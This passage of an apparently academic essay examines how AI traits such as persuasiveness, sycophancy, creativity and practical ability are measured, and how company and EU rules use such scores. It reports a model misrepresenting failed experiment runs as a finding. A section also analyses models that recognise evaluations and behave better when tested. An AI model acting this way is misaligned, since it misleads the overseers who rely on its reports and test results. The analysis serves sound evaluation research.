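Here x is the list of the model's test results, f contains its level on each factor, e is the error specific to each test, and the loadings in L show how strongly each test is linked to each factor. If persuasiveness is a single trait, opinion change, petition signatures and donations should all load strongly on the same factor (convergent evidence), and a trivia quiz should load much less on it (discriminant evidence). If the quiz loaded just as strongly, the factor would probably be general ability.

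Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks had in common. Models with more parameters (the values a model learns in training) tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a proxy for model size.

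The thesis proposes an alternative model in which size can influence each factor. It also converts the percentages of correct answers to log-odds, after allowing for guessing. This model produced three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, and the third on tasks that take several steps.

Kearns credits the treatment of size with removing the dominant factor, but the thesis's results suggest that converting the scores to log-odds was mostly responsible. A version with converted scores but no size variable produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The number of traits found in a set of scores can therefore depend on the units. The new model predicted results on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

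A similar analysis of persuasion would need to measure several human outcomes for each proposed trait on the same models, test the models' general capability, and record message length. It would also need many more models than anyone has tested on people. The larger human trials described so far covered 24 models writing single messages and 19 holding conversations. An earlier factor analysis that Kearns discusses used 29 models, and its results fit the data much less well than the usual standards require. Testing 30 models on eight outcomes each, with 1,600 people per result, would take 384,000 participants.

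Collecting all eight outcomes from the same people would cut that to 48,000. But people who want to please the researchers might both report a new opinion and sign the petition, making the outcomes look more closely related than they are. Effects on opinions and on signing barely correlated in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which is some reason to doubt that one factor would be enough.

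### The same effect in different units

The conversations in the first petition experiment raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. How impressive that is depends on how many people would have signed anyway. If 30% of the control group had signed, the rise would be from 30% to 42.8%, and the odds ratio would be

(42.8/57.2) / (30/70) ≈ 1.7

If only 5% had signed, the same increase of 12.8 percentage points would raise the rate to 17.8%, with an odds ratio of about 4.1. The number of signatures would grow by 43% in the first case and more than triple in the second.

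Percentage points are useful to a campaign that wants signatures, because they give the number of extra signatures per hundred conversations. Odds ratios may be better for comparing persuaders across petitions of different popularity, but the two units can rank the same persuaders differently. Suppose model A raises signing from 5% to 15% on an obscure petition, and model B raises it from 40% to 52% on a popular one. B has the larger gain in percentage points (12 versus 10), but A has the larger odds ratio (3.4 versus 1.6). The tester could avoid this problem by giving both models the same petitions.

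Even with the same question and the same people, the scoring method can change how models rank. Among people who began opposed to a $15 minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect on the share who ended up in favour. By average movement on the five-point answer scale, it came third, with 0.41 against 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Gemini 3. These differences were within the margin of error, but the two scores can also diverge without any noise, because the share leaves out movement that stops short of agreement.

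### What happens when studies are averaged

Meta-analysts compare effects measured in different units by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome. Hedges' g does this with a correction for small samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* used it to combine experiments that compared language models with human persuaders. It included seven studies found by May 2025, with 12 results from 17,422 participants. The average g was 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which shows no detectable overall difference between AI and people.

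The results varied a good deal around that average. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond sampling error, was 76%. If the 12 results were about equally precise, the true differences would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.11, and g would lie between −0.2 and 0.2 in most settings. So an average near zero is compatible with AI having a modest advantage in some settings and people having one in others.

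The researchers tested whether the model, the subject and whether the exchange was interactive could explain the variation. None of these factors was significant alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but the combined analysis estimated six coefficients from only 12 results. One coefficient implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors were held constant, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that the combined analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it may reflect chance patterns in these results.

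Standardized results also still measure different outcomes, which here ranged from compliance during a quiz to ratings of vaccination messages. The size of g depends on how much answers vary within the sample. A 5-point difference gives a g of 0.2 when the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and 0.5 when the standard deviation is 10.

The choice of studies can also change a meta-analysis's conclusion. In *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched for studies and repeated the meta-analysis. They combined 20 results from eight studies, five of which were in the original, and got a g of 0.14 with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. One of the three added studies was included by mistake, because it measured whether people preferred AI-written messages, not whether the messages persuaded them.

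Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. The intervals overlap, but a tolerance of 0.20 is ten times the original estimate. Readers would conclude from the first analysis alone that AI and people are about equally persuasive, but from the second alone that AI is ahead.

### A score of the model or of the set-up

Elicitation, the prompting, training and settings a tester uses to bring out a behaviour, often matters as much as the choice of model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training for persuasion raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the AI's message length and speed removed its 4-point lead over coached debaters.

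The set-up may also affect how much models' scores differ. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested five models that promoted sponsored products, which people choosing at random would pick 20% of the time. In a condition that called for subtle persuasion, between 28.7% and 50.6% of people chose a sponsored product, depending on the model. That range was wider than in the other conditions, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 80 people in the lowest-scoring group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

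These scores depend on the set-up, but they can still be useful for comparing models. A company that has already settled on a prompt and an interface needs to know which model is more persuasive with them. But when a score is published under the model's name alone, readers can't tell which prompts it is supposed to represent.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how well language models' judgments match intended outcomes, treats its three kinds of prompt as a sample of the strategies that people commonly use. An average over such a sample is a reasonable guide to ordinary use, but not to what a scammer could do, because a scammer would look for the prompt that works best.

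Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 ranks higher depends on how their scores are combined. Claude leads by about 3 points when the two prompts count equally, but the models are tied, at 20.3 and 20.4, when each is scored on its better prompt. An average weighted by actual use would put GPT-5 ahead only if more than about three-quarters of operators used something like the plain prompt.

The maximum is the most relevant figure for deliberate misuse, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a tester tries eight equally good prompts and estimates the effect of each with a standard error of 1 point. The prompt with the highest estimate will look, on average, about 1.4 points better than it is. The tester can correct this by choosing the prompt with one group of participants and measuring its effect on another. The maximum can also be too low, since somebody else may find a better prompt or train the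 model further. Testers should therefore report how many prompts they tried and how much training they did, and put the same effort into both models in a comparison.

A profile reports the results separately by topic, audience, prompt and outcome. Making each entry precise takes more participants, and a developer can still advertise the most flattering one. But readers can calculate an average or a maximum from a profile, though not the reverse, and they can check whether one model wins everywhere. Chen, Kalla and Le report results for eight combinations of issue, side and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 in all eight, while Claude and GPT-5 won four each. If Claude and Grok were equally persuasive, one of them would win all eight less than 1% of the time, so it is fair to call Claude more persuasive than Grok, at least for immediate opinions on these issues.

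## Whether other traits are as hard to score as persuasiveness

Researchers can disagree about whether persuasiveness poses an unusual measurement problem. Wallach and colleagues offer their procedure for any concept a tester might want to measure in a generative model, so on their view "persuasive", "creative" and "sycophantic" each need an explicit definition and evidence. The experimenters' case gives a reason to treat persuasiveness differently. If a model's persuasiveness is simply its effect on people, testers can observe it more directly than they can observe creativity. That might make persuasiveness easier to score than other traits, because the tester knows what to look for, or harder, because every score needs human participants.

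### Personality

Psychologists measure personality mainly with questionnaires. A common one, the Big Five Inventory, covers extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and openness. Researchers have given the same questionnaires to chatbots and published the scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

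Their objection rests on how psychologists build a questionnaire. They write items, give them to a sample of the people they want to measure (here, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89), and keep the items whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. In a factor model of the kind Kearns applied to benchmarks, the answer to item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, α_i is the item's baseline, λ_i is its loading, and ε_i is noise. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its items work the same way in two different groups. Psychologists estimated the loadings from people, and nothing guarantees that they hold for chatbots. Sühr and colleagues give the example of schoolchildren sitting a university maths exam. Differences in their marks might mostly reflect who can look up answers on a phone without getting caught.

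People who agree with "I am outgoing" tend to disagree with "I am quiet", so a personality questionnaire reverses the scoring of the second item. A chatbot that answers "strongly agree" to both items then gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for extraversion, as does one that answers "strongly disagree" to both. Human averages on the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66, so a chatbot that repeats one answer can look like a fairly ordinary person. According to Sühr and colleagues, an earlier study found that this seems to happen even in some of the larger models trained to follow instructions, and that models' answers did not vary together as people's do.

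Random answers can look human too. Each trait score averages 12 items. A random choice from 1 to 5 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so the average of 12 has a standard deviation of √(2/12) ≈ 0.41. A random score would fall within half a point of the human average about 76% of the time for negative emotionality (2.89) and 38% of the time for agreeableness (3.66). A study that reports a "human-like" personality from average scores is therefore using a test that random answers would often pass. Sühr and colleagues describe a similar mistake with saliency maps, pictures that mark which parts of an image supposedly led a program to its decision. The maps looked convincing until researchers found that many methods produced similar maps for networks with random weights.

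Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read human-like traits into such scores. That seems too strong, since they also accept that nobody can prove language models lack personality. Their narrower claim is easier to defend, and researchers can test it by checking whether the Big Five model explains chatbots' answers as well as it explains people's. Even if it did, the scores might not predict what a chatbot does, because the Big Five describes the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues want tests built for AI systems, or at least human tests recalibrated on them.

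The same objection applies to simulated audiences in persuasion research. When GPT-4.1-mini plays the audience, a model answers attitude questions designed for people. A human trial avoids this problem because people answer the questions and the chatbot only talks to them.

### Sycophancy

Testers can observe sycophancy in what a model writes, without asking the model about itself, but they have to decide what counts as sycophancy. One definition is giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Another is protecting the user's self-image, for example by praising a weak essay or approving of bad behaviour.

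The first definition can be scored against known correct answers. The tester asks factual questions, objects to the correct answers without giving a reason, and counts how many the model abandons. This test needs a control condition, as a persuasion trial does, because models sometimes change their answers even when nobody objects. If a model abandons 30% of its correct answers after an objection and 20% when the tester merely repeats the question, only the difference of 10 percentage points is due to the objection. The tester should also object to some wrong answers, because otherwise a model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score.

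The second definition has no answer key, so the tester needs a baseline for how much praise a weak essay deserves. That baseline would probably come from independent readers, and people disagree about when tact becomes flattery.

The two definitions can easily rank models differently. Suppose model A gives up 5% of its correct answers under pressure but praises 70% of weak essays, while model B gives up 25% and praises 20%. A is less sycophantic on the first definition and B on the second. A developer could produce a model like A by training it to keep its correct answers under pressure without also training how it gives feedback on essays.

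To find out whether the scores reflect one trait, a tester could run both tests on many models and correlate the results. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.83 across 12 models, but about 0.26 to 0.68 across 50. Sycophancy is much easier to study this way than persuasiveness, because once the tester has the questions, the essays and the readers' baseline, adding another 38 models takes only computing time.

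That advantage disappears if the tester cares about what sycophancy does to users. Someone worried that flattery makes people overconfident would have to measure users' confidence after they talk to the model and compare it with a control group's.

### Creativity

Researchers sometimes measure originality with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar wording and meaning close together. The further a new text is from earlier ones, the more original it is rated. This method doesn't measure quality, though most people expect creative work to be good as well as new. A page of random words would score high because it would be far from every existing story.

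*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) explains why distance is doubtful even as a measure of originality. A text's embedding reflects the idea the tester cares about, but also its topic, style and length. Suppose, generously, that an embedding keeps the two apart, with the idea in one set of numbers (c) and everything else in another (z). The squared distance between texts i and j is then

‖e_i − e_j‖² = ‖c_i − c_j‖² + ‖z_i − z_j‖²

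and the total doesn't reveal which part produced it. In an invented example, a tester compares two new stories with an existing one:

| | Difference in idea | Difference in topic and style | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A: new idea, familiar setting | 3 | 1 | √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2 |
| Story B: old idea, set on a submarine and full of naval jargon | 1 | 4 | √(1 + 16) ≈ 4.1 |

The measure ranks B as more original. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings, has the same weakness. If two stories share a topic but have unrelated ideas, and the topic part of each embedding is three times as long as the idea part, their cosine similarity is (0 + 9)/(1 + 9) = 0.9, close to the maximum of 1.

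Real embeddings usually mix the idea and the topic in the same numbers. An embedding model that learns from unlabelled text can fit that text equally well whether the two are mixed or separate, so training doesn't favour separating them. *The Proxy Presumption* argues that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves, since a more faithful embedding also preserves more about topic and style.

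Agreement with human ratings doesn't show that a score is valid either, since readers may also favour unusual settings. The paper gives the example of a toxicity detector that matches human labels partly because the detector and the labellers both treat African American English as toxic.

One proposed remedy is to have a language model rewrite each story to keep its topic but remove its new idea, and then subtract the rewrite's score from the original's. In the example, a perfect rewrite would leave A at a distance of 1 and B at a distance of 4. The corrected scores would be about 2.2 for A and 0.1 for B, which puts them in the right order. But the model would have to recognize the new idea and remove nothing else, and somebody would have to validate that step too.

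*The Proxy Presumption* demonstrates some of its recommended checks on gratitude, a simpler concept. Eight variants of an embedding-based score agreed well on which short comments expressed thanks (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Features meant to capture topic could account for 78% of the variation in the score, which the paper treats as a warning sign. But those features came from the words in each comment, so they probably included "thanks" itself, which a gratitude score should depend on. The same problem would be worse for creativity. An unusual setting may be a large part of a story's originality or a distraction from it, and the tester has to decide which when defining creativity, before any statistical check can help.

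The paper also rated the evidence behind 17 influential measures of abstract social concepts, such as bias and ideology, that language-processing researchers published between 2020 and 2025. Eleven had rigorous evidence of reliability, one had rigorous evidence that it agreed with an independent measure of the same concept, and none had full evidence that its score didn't reflect topic or style. The sample is small, and the paper reports no check that a second rater would have given the same ratings. Still, Bean, Kearns and colleagues found a similar pattern in their far larger review of benchmarks.

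### Practical ability

Practical ability seems the easiest of these traits to score, because an employer can look at a piece of work and decide whether to accept it. But even for this trait, a convenient proxy and a direct test can give different results.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models from November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, where Fable had just set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But when Epoch graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

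*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the scoring used in an earlier round, in October. A model's score is the share of items its work satisfies on a checklist that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. The older Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. The round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

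A model can score 65% without being able to do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the work on every one of these tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models. An employer cares whether the whole piece of work is acceptable, and that can be rare even when the work meets most of the checklist. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with an independent probability of 90%, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

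The choice of tasks also affects the score. Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

With so few tasks, chance could explain part of the 17-point gap. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and Fable's lead had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average lead would be 20/√11 ≈ 6 points. The 95% interval for the average lead would then be about 4 to 30 points. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the interval would include zero. Either way, the result applies to the kind of work Epoch does.

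Another test of real work put the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis developed with 14 specialist partners. The tasks come from 11 fields where they expect advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and they deliberately leave out others, such as government and real estate. Even so, they describe Astra as bad at software engineering. Epoch had found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

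People can also disagree about what practical ability means, although they mostly disagree about which work to include. A law firm and a design studio may want different models, and each can choose one without settling what "ability" means.

Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An LLM judge would have been cheaper than hand grading, but it could have missed the shortcomings that the test was meant to find.

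### Models that recognize a test

A practical test can underestimate a model that doesn't try, but success on a new task is good evidence of ability, because a model can't write a good report unless it is able to. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of propensity, because a model that can detect the test might never flatter users during it but do so all the time elsewhere.

Let p_use be how often a model shows some behaviour in ordinary use, p_test how often it does so when it recognizes a test, and r the share of test conversations it recognizes. If the model behaves normally in the rest, the tester will observe

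(1 − r) × p_use + r × p_test

Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of ordinary conversations and 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of test conversations, the tester will observe a rate of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8%. If the next version recognizes 95%, the observed rate will drop to about 1.5%. The developer could report that flattery has almost halved, although the rate in ordinary conversations would still be 10%.

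More tests of the same kind won't help. The tester also can't simply correct the figure, because that would require knowing how the model behaves in ordinary use, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reported evidence for this concern. Their system cards describe models that show signs of recognizing evaluations, such as remarks in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Some newer models show more of these signs than their predecessors. Such remarks are an imperfect guide to r, since a model could recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, or could mention the possibility and then behave as usual. But a tester who finds many of them shouldn't treat a low rate of bad behaviour as reassuring.

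The problem directly affects scores for sycophancy and counts of manipulative cues. It affects scores for creativity and practical ability less, unless a model deliberately does poor work. Measures of a model's ability to persuade fall in between. If the model makes a full effort, a trial in which it is told to persuade people gives a fair estimate of its effect under those instructions, but doesn't show how often it would try to persuade anyone without being told to.

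Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, which should lower r, but they may struggle to keep up as models get better at noticing small oddities. Otherwise they depend on records of real use, which developers would have to share without compromising users' privacy.

### How the traits compare

| Trait | Is there a criterion outside the test? | Must people take part? | What do people disagree about in the definition? |
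|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | Yes: what people believe or do afterwards, compared with a control group | Yes, as the audience | Whether deception counts, and whether the goal is opinions or actions |
| Personality | Possibly: behaviour that the score ought to predict | No | Whether human traits apply to models at all |
| Sycophancy | For facts, an answer key; for praise, only other people's opinions | Only to set the baseline for praise | Whether it means giving in, flattering or both |
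| Creativity | Only weakly: the judgement of experts or readers | Yes, as judges | How to weigh originality against quality, and what counts as original |
| Practical ability | Yes: whether an employer would accept the work | Usually, as graders | Which kinds of work to include |

All five traits need an explicit definition, as the measurement theorists maintain, but persuasiveness is probably easier to score validly than personality or creativity. Once testers have defined persuasiveness, they can run a trial and record the outcome the definition refers to. The same is true of practical ability.

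Persuasiveness differs from other traits mainly in how many people it takes to measure. One expert can grade reports by ten models on the same task, and one set of factual questions can test any number of models for sycophancy. But someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a congestion charge with one chatbot no longer comes to the subject fresh, so the tester needs a different person for the next chatbot.

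## What decisions can rest on such scores

A research team that uses a persuasiveness score to choose its next prompt loses a little time if the score is wrong. A company that uses the same score to decide whether to release a model, or a regulator that uses it to justify a fine, could do much more damage. If validity depends on how a score is used, as Messick argued, evidence that is strong enough for choosing a prompt may be far too weak for issuing a fine.

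OpenAI tied its release decisions to persuasiveness in 2023 and stopped doing so in 2025.

### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks to track, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework had four risk levels, which applied to a model with its safeguards in place.

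| Level | What the model's content can do | What OpenAI would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Release |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as a newspaper op-ed or a talk with a random person | Release |
| High | Persuade about as well as "a country-wide change agent" | More development, but no release |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Only work that improves safety |

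OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, while a model could produce everything up to its own level with almost no effort. This sensibly brings scale into the definition, but the definitions become vaguer as the consequences become more serious. A tester can randomly assign people to read an op-ed or a model's article, but not to a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI didn't specify who would count as one. It called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

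The framework also sketched some tests, with "X%" in place of results. They covered political articles, long-term conversations with a digital "friend", donations, installing a browser extension, phishing emails, and whether employees would run code with a hidden backdoor. This mix of beliefs and actions was broader than in most later research. But the sketch described a medium-risk model, and OpenAI gave no example of a result that would rate a model as high risk.

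### What the GPT-4o rating rested on

The first detailed results came with GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety advisory group rated the model "borderline medium" for persuasion and low in the other three categories. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so the persuasion rating alone made GPT-4o medium risk overall.

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve". This result put GPT-4o marginally over a threshold OpenAI had registered in advance.

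It is unclear from the description whether "exceeded" means a higher estimate or a statistically significant lead. If the AI only had the higher estimate in three of the twelve comparisons, it was probably the weaker persuader, because a model as good as the professionals would lead in about six, and in three or fewer only 7% of the time. If the AI had a statistically significant lead in three, it was probably better on some topics, because chance would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

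The voice version raises a similar question. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a trial with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated voice as low risk. Yet its framework defined medium risk as persuasiveness "comparable" to that of a typical conversation, and it isn't obvious that 65% falls short of that. Registering the thresholds in advance kept OpenAI from picking convenient ones later, but the card's persuasion section doesn't give them.

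Stanford HAI advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Outsiders can't tell whether the claim and the test match for GPT-4o without knowing the thresholds. This mattered little, because OpenAI could release the model whether it was rated "low" or "medium". The company later removed both terms, saying they had played no operational part in its work.

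### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that the company's recent models had by then reached medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing this risk before release and instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

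OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for two main reasons. The first is that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole, such as standards for labelling where content came from. The second is that the framework covers only severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

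OpenAI's five criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new (people couldn't already cause the same harm without frontier AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which of them persuasion fails. Severity can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 version set nearly the same bar and still included persuasion. The last criterion might exclude it, since most changes of opinion fade and people can hear the other side, although a country can't easily rerun an election. Poor measurability would have been a defensible reason for dropping the high and critical levels, but OpenAI didn't cite it.

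Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no society could respond adequately to a model at the old critical level. He thinks a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He seems right about tracking, since a company that has stopped testing is unlikely to notice a gradual rise in risk. Losing the high threshold mattered less, because OpenAI had never described a test that could show a model had crossed it.

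Unlike a trial, monitoring after release can reveal that a campaign is using a model to write to voters. But it can't show how many voters changed their minds, because there is no control group. It also misses anyone who runs a copy of a model on their own computers.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every covered model and uses slower "deep dives" to check them. This arrangement would have suited persuasion quite well, with automated tests as the scalable evaluations and human trials as the deep dives, as long as the trials sometimes included models with unremarkable automated scores.

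The framework still affects releases in other areas. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and says OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result. The threshold concerns the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. This ability is much easier to verify than the power to sway a country, because an expert can check whether a flaw is real and the attack works.

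A good result is harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, a low score for manipulation does not establish that a model will avoid manipulation in other settings.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and the EU's rules

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, systematically and substantially enough that one could reasonably expect severe harm.

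Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the manipulation results that DeepMind published for Gemini 3 Pro. Those methods fit the part of the threshold about changing beliefs, and partly fit the part about behaviour. To show that severe harm is likely, DeepMind would also have to estimate who might misuse the model, how many people they could reach and what those people would then do. No odds ratio from the trial corresponds to the threshold, so the company has to judge whether the results meet it.

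Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. It also covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. In both cases, the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

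Developers who sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess this risk for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

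Signatories also promise rigorous evaluations, with high internal validity (sound results in the setting tested), external validity (results that hold outside it) and reproducibility. This promise is closer to what measurement theorists want than anything in the two companies' frameworks. But researchers could meet all three standards and still measure the wrong thing. For example, they could measure persuasion by honest argument and report the result as manipulation.

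The rules call for different evidence, and existing tests supply only part of it.

| Rule | Evidence it would need | What tests supply now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "high" level (2023–2025) | Effects on a whole country, in competition with rival messages | Opinion change after one conversation or article |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Effects on consequential decisions, and an estimate of likely misuse | Belief change and small commitments in three domains |
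| Article 5 of the AI Act | A manipulative technique, its effect on a decision, and the resulting or likely harm | Counts of manipulative cues, and changes in low-stakes or imaginary choices |
| The EU Code | What a capable, determined operator could achieve with the model, and reasons to expect the same outside the test | Effects under a few prompts, mostly on paid participants |

### Harm that a trial can't cause

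Akbulut and colleagues could not test for significant harm because causing it would be indefensible, so they measured outcomes well short of it. They ended each session with a debriefing and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. They argue these outcomes still matter because a small harm to each person could become a large one across a society.

Ethics is only part of the difficulty. Suppose an ethics board did allow a trial to record serious harm, and none occurred among 10,000 people. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is then about

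3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

Among 100 million users, that could mean anywhere from no cases to 30,000. A trial can therefore be big enough to find a new way of persuading people but far too small to rule out rare but serious harm.

Article 5 also requires a link between the technique and a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. A trial measures only an average effect, but it can put a lower limit on how often the technique made the difference. In the emotional scenarios that Sabour and colleagues tested, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with a manipulative agent and 12.8% with a neutral one. So, sampling error aside, the agent made the difference in at least

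(42.3 − 12.8) / 42.3 ≈ 70%

of the cases where people switched. A court might find that useful, although the dilemmas were imaginary.

An investigator would probably have to combine several kinds of evidence, because none could establish a breach on its own. A company's instructions to its model can reveal a manipulative technique, and complaints or bank records can reveal harm. A trial with imaginary money can test whether the technique changes financial decisions.

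### A limit of 10 points and an estimate of 8

Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model that raises the share of people who sign a petition by more than 10 percentage points over a control group. A trial of a new model, with about 2,100 people in each group, estimates a rise of 8 points (95% interval 5 to 11).

The regulator's rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The model passes if the rule requires only the estimate to be below 10, but fails if it requires the entire interval to be below 10. The model also passes if the regulator can block a model only when the entire interval is above 10.

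A more careful approach weighs the costs of the two possible errors. The standard error is 3/1.96, or about 1.5 points. If all effects seemed about equally likely before the trial, there is roughly a 10% chance that the true effect exceeds 10. Holding the model back is then the better choice if

p × L > (1 − p) × D

where p is the chance that the model exceeds the limit, L is the loss from releasing a model that does, and D is the loss from holding back one that doesn't. With p at 10%, L has to be more than about nine times D.

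Statistics can't supply that ratio. A developer may think mainly of the revenue it would lose during a delay, while an election official may think of a vote that can't be rerun. The ratio also depends on whether the decision can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Regulators also have options between release and refusal, such as barring political campaigns from using the model until a larger trial is complete.

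The interval from 5 to 11 reflects only chance in who took part. It leaves out uncertainty about whether the petitions were typical, whether participants signed to please the researchers, and whether someone could write a better prompt. The table shows how these uncertainties change the decision. Its second and third rows assume that they could put the true figure above or below the estimate, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The last row assumes that a determined operator could find a prompt that is a third more effective.

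| What the regulator allows for | Chance that the effect exceeds 10 points | Hold the model back if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 10% | 9 times D |
| Sampling error and other doubts | 28% | 2.6 times D |
| The same doubts, with four times as many participants | 26% | 2.9 times D |
| Sampling error and a better prompt | 63% | 0.6 times D |

Quadrupling the number of participants barely helps once the other sources of uncertainty are included, because it reduces only the sampling error. The money would be better spent on more petitions and prompts. The better prompt in the last row is plausible, since the best strategy in the petition experiments described earlier increased signing nearly 1.5 times as much as the weakest.

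In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, however, covert persuasion in ordinary use had about a twentieth of the effect of an open conversation on the yes-or-no question. If the same ratio applied here, the 8 points would shrink to about 0.4. The rule therefore has to specify which effect it limits, because the model may be over the limit for what a determined campaign could do with it but far under the limit for what happens to ordinary users.

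A limit on persuasiveness scores also has to specify the control group, because the choice of control group changed GPT-4o's score threefold in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. A developer free to choose its own could pick one that brings its model's score under the limit.

Signatories of the EU Code agree to include a safety margin for the limitations of their assessments, such as a failure to bring out a model's full ability. With a margin of 3 points, the working limit in this example would be 7, and the model would fail. The margin is an honest way to handle uncertainty that nobody can calculate, if the developer sets it before seeing the result.

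### Who does the measuring

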